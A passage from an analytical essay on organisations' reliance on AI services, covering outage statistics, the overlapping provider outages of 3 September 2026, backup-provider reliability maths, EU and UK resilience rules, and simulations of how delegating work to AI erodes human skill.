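Maven seems to have moved much faster than Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months. If Michael is right that the move happened months before September, it took roughly four months or less. Putting a different model into a platform that the military has already approved may require less scrutiny than approving a new system. Officials may also have given the work priority. They may have tested the replacements less thoroughly, in which case fixing mistakes later may take up some of the time they saved.

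These figures probably make removal look harder than it usually is. The researchers chose to study the accounting firm because its accountants were struggling, and reporters followed the Pentagon because of its public quarrel with Anthropic. Easy removals, such as a company replacing a little-used chatbot over a weekend, attract no attention.

The two cases are also evidence about different things. The accounting firm replaced its program with a system that did less, so its accountants had to do the work themselves and discovered that they couldn't. The Pentagon mostly replaced one language model with others. Its experience shows a good deal about the difficulty of switching, but very little about whether its staff could still do the work without any of these models.

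## Can backup providers and manual fallbacks replace the system?

An organisation can prepare to lose an AI system by arranging a second provider or a manual fallback. A second provider keeps AI available when the first one fails, unless the same problem takes out both. A manual fallback works even when every provider is down, but it is slower, and someone has to remember how to do it. Both make dependence much safer for organisations that have tested them in advance, though keeping either ready for everything is too expensive.

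### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which measures internet performance, runs Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* summarises Ookla's analysis of American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

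These are counts of complaints, which rise with the number of users. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and steady reports from mid-July, as more people adopted it. If Ookla took the median over the whole period, the quiet months would have lowered Claude's median. If a service has a median of 100 reports a day, it needs more than 1,000 for a disruption day. Once it has 11 times as many users as on that median day, it would pass that threshold on an ordinary day.

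Growth in users probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Reports about Claude nearly tripled from February to March 2026, and they clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models. So growth in use may have caused real failures as well as more reports. ChatGPT seems to have become more reliable. Its median number of daily reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, although it had more than 900 million weekly users by then.

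The providers' own figures are a better guide to how much downtime an outage plan has to cover. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found that in early September OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its chat service. That is about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. Both companies average over all models and subscription types, so some customers will have had more downtime. OpenAI also reported 100% for Codex, which had failed for some users the day before, so the figures can miss partial outages.

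### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California, and come from the companies' incident records and statements as reported in the press.

| Company | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
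| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | 14:43 | 16:55, after a first fix at 15:17 | A routing error |

Anthropic's updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), show how slowly the extent of an outage can become clear. At 13:26 the company was investigating errors in three models. It had identified the cause by 13:41, but at 13:50 it published a longer list of affected models. By 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems, so a customer who could use another Claude model may have been working again almost an hour before the outage officially ended.

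The trouble spread to products built on these models. Cursor, a programming tool, had problems for more than two hours and blamed errors at Anthropic, according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026). Access to two providers was not much protection either. In *AI* (2026), Duke University's IT department, Duke OIT, reported trouble with both Claude and OpenAI's services.

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's trouble to the end of Anthropic's. But OpenAI fixed its routing error after 34 minutes, and its status page then recorded a separate period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The time when all three were badly impaired may therefore have been closer to half an hour.

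Nobody has established a shared cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failure of their cloud services that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some coverage blamed a Microsoft data centre region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found nothing in Microsoft's incident history to support this.

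A link between the Claude and Grok outages is more plausible. Anthropic rents all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and the two services failed within minutes of each other. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage but did not name them. But Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed, and it also uses other companies' data centres. OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later, and OpenAI did not mention Memphis or the other two companies in its explanation.

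### What a second provider adds

Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%, which is less than an hour a year. The calculation doesn't hold if a single event can disable both.

Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that a provider is down at any given moment, and β the share of its downtime that comes from causes it has in common with the other. Shared causes take out both providers with probability βp. Each provider also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p, and those separate failures coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)². So the probability that both are down is approximately

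βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 0.1, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both providers down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.030% | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.503% | 44 |
| 1 | 1% | 88 |

With β = 0.1, a second provider still removes almost nine-tenths of the downtime, but the firm is without AI nearly 11 times as long as it would be if the providers failed independently. Adding a third provider saves only about another 40 minutes a year if the shared causes affect all three. The firm would gain much more by replacing its second provider with one that has less in common with the first. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.02 saves almost seven hours a year.

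Nobody seems to have measured β for AI providers, and the outages of 3 September are only weak evidence of its value. If ChatGPT and Claude had failed independently at the rates they reported, they would both have been down at the same time for about three minutes every 90 days on average. An overlap as long as the 93 minutes that day would then happen roughly once every eight years. This makes coincidence seem less likely, but people are examining this overlap because it was remarkable. Outages may also cluster because providers release updates and face their heaviest demand at similar hours, which would raise β even if the companies shared no equipment.

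A backup AI service can fail at the same time as the main one if both depend on the same infrastructure. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* points out that an AI service can fail in the product itself, in the provider's systems for logging in and allocating capacity, in a cloud company's data centre, or in the network services that connect users to it. In October 2025, failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds spread to AI platforms. OpenAI (2026) attributed an outage of almost seven hours on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. After a partial recovery, that provider's automatic defences against attack caused further disruption. A backup from another AI company would have kept working if that company used a different infrastructure provider, but customers can rarely find out which provider an AI company uses.

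When services share infrastructure, deliberately withdrawing it can also affect more than one of them. Elon Musk said that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computing capacity it leases to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, with Musk presumably deciding what counts as harm. Anthropic's customers have no contract with SpaceX and may not know that they depend on it.

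### When everyone switches at once

A backup can also fail because so many people turn to it. Many Claude users switched to rivals during the March outages. Suppose a large provider receives 60 million requests an hour, and a smaller rival receives 20 million and can serve at most 30 million. If the large provider fails and a quarter of its requests move to the rival, the rival receives 35 million, 5 million more than it can serve. The rival's existing customers, who were unaffected by the first outage, then have an outage too.

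In this kind of failure, the first outage causes the second, so the two have no common cause in the usual sense. For customers, the effect is the same as a higher β. It is also worse in an emergency than in a test, because a firm that tests its backup at a quiet time is the only one switching, while in an emergency many firms switch at once.

Some users suggested that this happened on 3 September, when people moved from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT. The order of events fits, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not say that extra demand caused it. I would want more evidence before concluding that one provider's customers had overwhelmed another. An earlier OpenAI outage shows how overload can happen within one company. According to OpenAI, a configuration change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and some users could not load the site for about 40 minutes.

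A firm can protect itself by paying its second provider to reserve capacity. It could also keep a smaller model on its own hardware, as Notebookcheck suggests. The smaller model's answers would be worse than those of the best online models, but the firm would not be competing with anyone for capacity, and an outage at a cloud company would not affect it.

### A backup that gives different answers

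Even when the second provider is working, its model may respond differently to the same prompts. The firm with 40 prompts for product descriptions would need 120 hours to test and rewrite them, which it can't do during a two-hour outage. It has to do the work beforehand and repeat some of it whenever either provider changes its model.

Using an untested backup can be worse than waiting. Suppose an insurer's usual model sends 98% of incoming letters to the right department, and the backup sends 90%. If 500 letters arrive during a two-hour outage, switching to the backup sends 40 more of them to the wrong department, and nobody may notice for days. If the insurer waits, all 500 letters are delayed by up to two hours.

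Ticong recommends testing a backup by temporarily removing the main model from a task. Staff should then be able to finish it without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. Software that relies on one provider's interface also needs switching instructions written in advance. I would also compare the two models' output on the same cases, since a backup can pass Ticong's test and still send letters to the wrong department.

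Vincent reported that the Pentagon's Emil Michael said it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", quite apart from its dispute with Anthropic. He was worried about quality more than outages, since staff would have been stuck with the Pentagon's only model if it had fallen behind its competitors. A second provider helps most when a model falls behind, when it is retired, or when an order affects one company. Shared infrastructure matters much less in those cases, and there is often time to move the work to the other provider.

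### Deciding which systems need a fallback

No firm can afford a tested alternative for every use of AI. To decide which uses to prioritise, Shelby proposes a matrix that sorts them into four tiers by substitutability and criticality. Criticality is how much a failure would disrupt a service that the firm has to keep running.

| Tier | Kind of dependency | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no workable fallback | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
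| 2 | Critical, but the firm could switch or run a reduced service | Set limits on disruption and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Not critical, with no workable fallback | Watch that it doesn't become critical |
| 4 | Not critical and easy to replace | Ordinary monitoring |

In Shelby's imaginary British financial firm, the customer-service assistant, which is backed by a staffed contact centre, is in tier 2. The payment-monitoring system is in tier 1 because the firm has scrapped the old engine. The firm could move this system to tier 2 by maintaining a set of fallback rules, which would cost money every year but would let it keep checking payments if the system failed.

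The same outside provider supplies the assistant, several internal tools and a system that reads new customers' documents. Each may have an adequate fallback, but all of them could stop at once. Shelby therefore recommends assessing the provider as a whole, which can reveal problems that the matrix alone would miss. For example, the contact centre and the team that signs up new customers might both plan to borrow the same 20 people in an outage, when together they would need 40.

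Shelby also wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a system can become before they treat it as failed. The payments team could run 200 old payments with known answers through the system every morning and switch to the fallback rules if it gets more than ten wrong. This test would catch some of the silent changes that ordinary monitoring misses, but only those that affect payments similar to the old ones.

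The matrix is a sensible way to set priorities, but its examples are invented, and Shelby offers no evidence that firms using it cope better with interruptions. The matrix also relies on people judging their own fallbacks honestly. A manager who believes her team could return to manual work will put the system in tier 2, and only a rehearsal will show whether it belongs in tier 1.

### What financial regulators require

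Some of this is already law for financial firms in the EU. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers AI systems that support a financial service just as it covers other information technology.

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. It must also document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running. DORA separately requires most firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year.

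Britain's critical third parties regime puts duties on the providers themselves. The Treasury can designate a provider if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated provider must regularly test whether it could keep its most important services running through severe but plausible disruption. It must also have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way, including helping to transfer it and returning customers' data. Separate British rules on outsourcing cover firms' own exit plans. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies.

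A bank can find out how much it relies on one AI company, but not how many other banks would turn to the same backup on the same day. The British approach can deal with this because a regulator can ask all the banks about their backups.

Both sets of rules leave gaps. A bank's well-tested exit plan might take nine months, which is no help in a two-hour outage and too slow if a provider retires a model with 60 days' notice. The word "sufficiently" is also vague enough that a firm could count a meeting as a test. And the rules cover only financial firms, which leaves out the payroll company, the benefits agency and most other organisations that use AI.

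### Hospitals and pilots

Hospitals have had manual fallbacks for their electronic records for years. When the system goes down, staff are supposed to switch to paper. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) found 76 reports that explicitly involved downtime among 80,381 reports of patient safety incidents. Almost half of the 76 concerned laboratory tests, including problems with identifying patients and passing on results. In 46% of the 76 reports, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or the hospital had none. Only 28% described staff carrying out the procedures successfully.

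People file these reports when something has gone wrong, so a hospital that handled a day of downtime perfectly would not appear in them. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often paper fallbacks fail, but they do suggest that a written procedure alone should not count as a fallback. The staff in these incidents still knew their medicine but had trouble with the practical side of working without the system, and rehearsals are good at finding such problems.

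Aviation puts more emphasis on maintaining the skill itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued two safety alerts encouraging airlines to give pilots more manual flying, for example when their workload is low. Airlines can decide how far to follow these recommendations. The alerts may also partly target the wrong weakness. The airline pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator could still handle the controls but lost track of the flight. If those pilots were typical, flying by hand in quiet conditions while the computer navigates practises the skill that pilots retain best.

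An office could make the same mistake. If an analyst spends her weekly session without AI typing up a familiar report, she may stay fast at typing but forget how to choose the right data. She would do better to practise a difficult part of her job that nobody else could do for her in an outage.

### A simulation in which outages help

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, used a simulation to estimate how much practice people need. In their model, people who lose access to AI now and then end up more capable than people who always have it. The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

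dH/dt = a(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − fHD,

where a is how fast people learn, f is how fast they forget, and ε is a small number that lets someone with no skill begin to learn.

The first term of the formula is learning, which shrinks as people delegate more, because they get less practice. It is also small when they have little skill to build on. The second term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. Take a fairly skilled person with H = 0.8, and let a = 0.05, f = 0.02 and ε = 0.01. If she delegates a fifth of her work, she learns 0.0065 per step and forgets 0.0032, so she improves. If she delegates half, she learns 0.0041 and forgets 0.0080, so she gets worse.

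In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others around them delegate. This can become a vicious circle, since people who get worse have more reason to delegate. The simulation followed 100 simulated people for 200 steps, with AI about 90% as capable as a human expert. At random steps, the AI became unavailable to everyone.

| Share of steps without AI | Average capability at the end |
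|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.160 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.346 |

Making AI unavailable a quarter of the time therefore raised capability 2.7-fold. This result depends on the assumption that whenever the AI is unavailable, everyone does the work by hand and learns from it. People often put the work off or lower their standards instead, as some did during the four days without language models. If the firm has a good backup provider, its staff may switch to another model and get no practice.

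The model also leaves out the harm outages cause. A hospital could not switch off its systems a quarter of the time to keep its staff sharp. Real outages are much too rare to have the effect Park and colleagues describe, since ChatGPT and Claude were down about 0.4% and 0.6% of the time. If the model is right, people would have to practise deliberately to stay sharp.

Park and colleagues also tested requiring people to do some tasks without AI. Baseline capability was 0.159, because this version included a few AI failures. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised it by 92%, to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full capability. People had to do 40% of tasks without AI to get just above half.

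There is little reason to trust the model's exact numbers. Park and colleagues based each forgetting rate on a single measured decline, drawn from studies of students, colonoscopy doctors, pilots and satellite navigation. They counted the whole drop in the Polish colonoscopy study as lost skill, although it may have had other causes. They also treated 38% of pilots failing certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability. The model fits maths scores from 15 countries well, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but they accept that this doesn't establish causation.

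They also argue that capability collapses once AI passes a threshold of about 85% of expert performance, and that the loss is practically irreversible. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact", which is fair. The claim about irreversibility is weaker. They say someone with no skill who stopped using AI would need about 2,000 steps to regain half of full capability. Using their equation and their values for a and ε, I get about 92, less than half the length of the simulation. The accountants who had forgotten how to handle fixed assets were also clearly improving after about two years.

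People need regular practice to keep a skill, and probably more of it when they delegate nearly everything. Bainbridge made the same point earlier about plant operators. For almost every kind of office work, we don't know how much practice is enough.

### How much practice is worth paying for

Park and colleagues consider one day a week without AI worthwhile because they estimate that productivity falls by about 20% on those days. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often people need the skill they practise on those days.

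The insurer's eight remaining claims handlers each process 90 claims a day with the assistant and 60 without it, or 70 if their skills had not eroded. If one unaided day a week were enough to keep them at 70, each handler would process 20 fewer claims on each practice day, a total of 7,040 fewer for the team over 44 working weeks. In return, the team would process 80 more claims on each day the assistant was down. The insurer would need 88 days of outages a year to make up the lost claims.

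At the availability that OpenAI and Anthropic report, it can expect one or two. Judged by claim volume alone, weekly practice for everyone is clearly a waste. It begins to make sense if some claims can't wait. A family whose house has burned down may need money for a hotel that night, and a three-day delay could do far more harm than delays to 88 routine claims.

But if the insurer gets fewer than 140 urgent claims a day, two well-practised handlers can deal with all of them, at a quarter of the cost of eight. They could spend their unaided days on the most difficult claims and compare their decisions with the assistant's, which would also catch some of its mistakes.

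The other six could take part in a yearly drill in which the insurer switches the assistant off for a day. If each person's output falls from 90 claims to 60, the whole team will process 240 fewer claims that day. The insurer will find problems, such as outdated claim forms or a password for the old system that only one person knows, and it is much better to find them on a quiet day than during a flood, although the drill won't restore anyone's skill.
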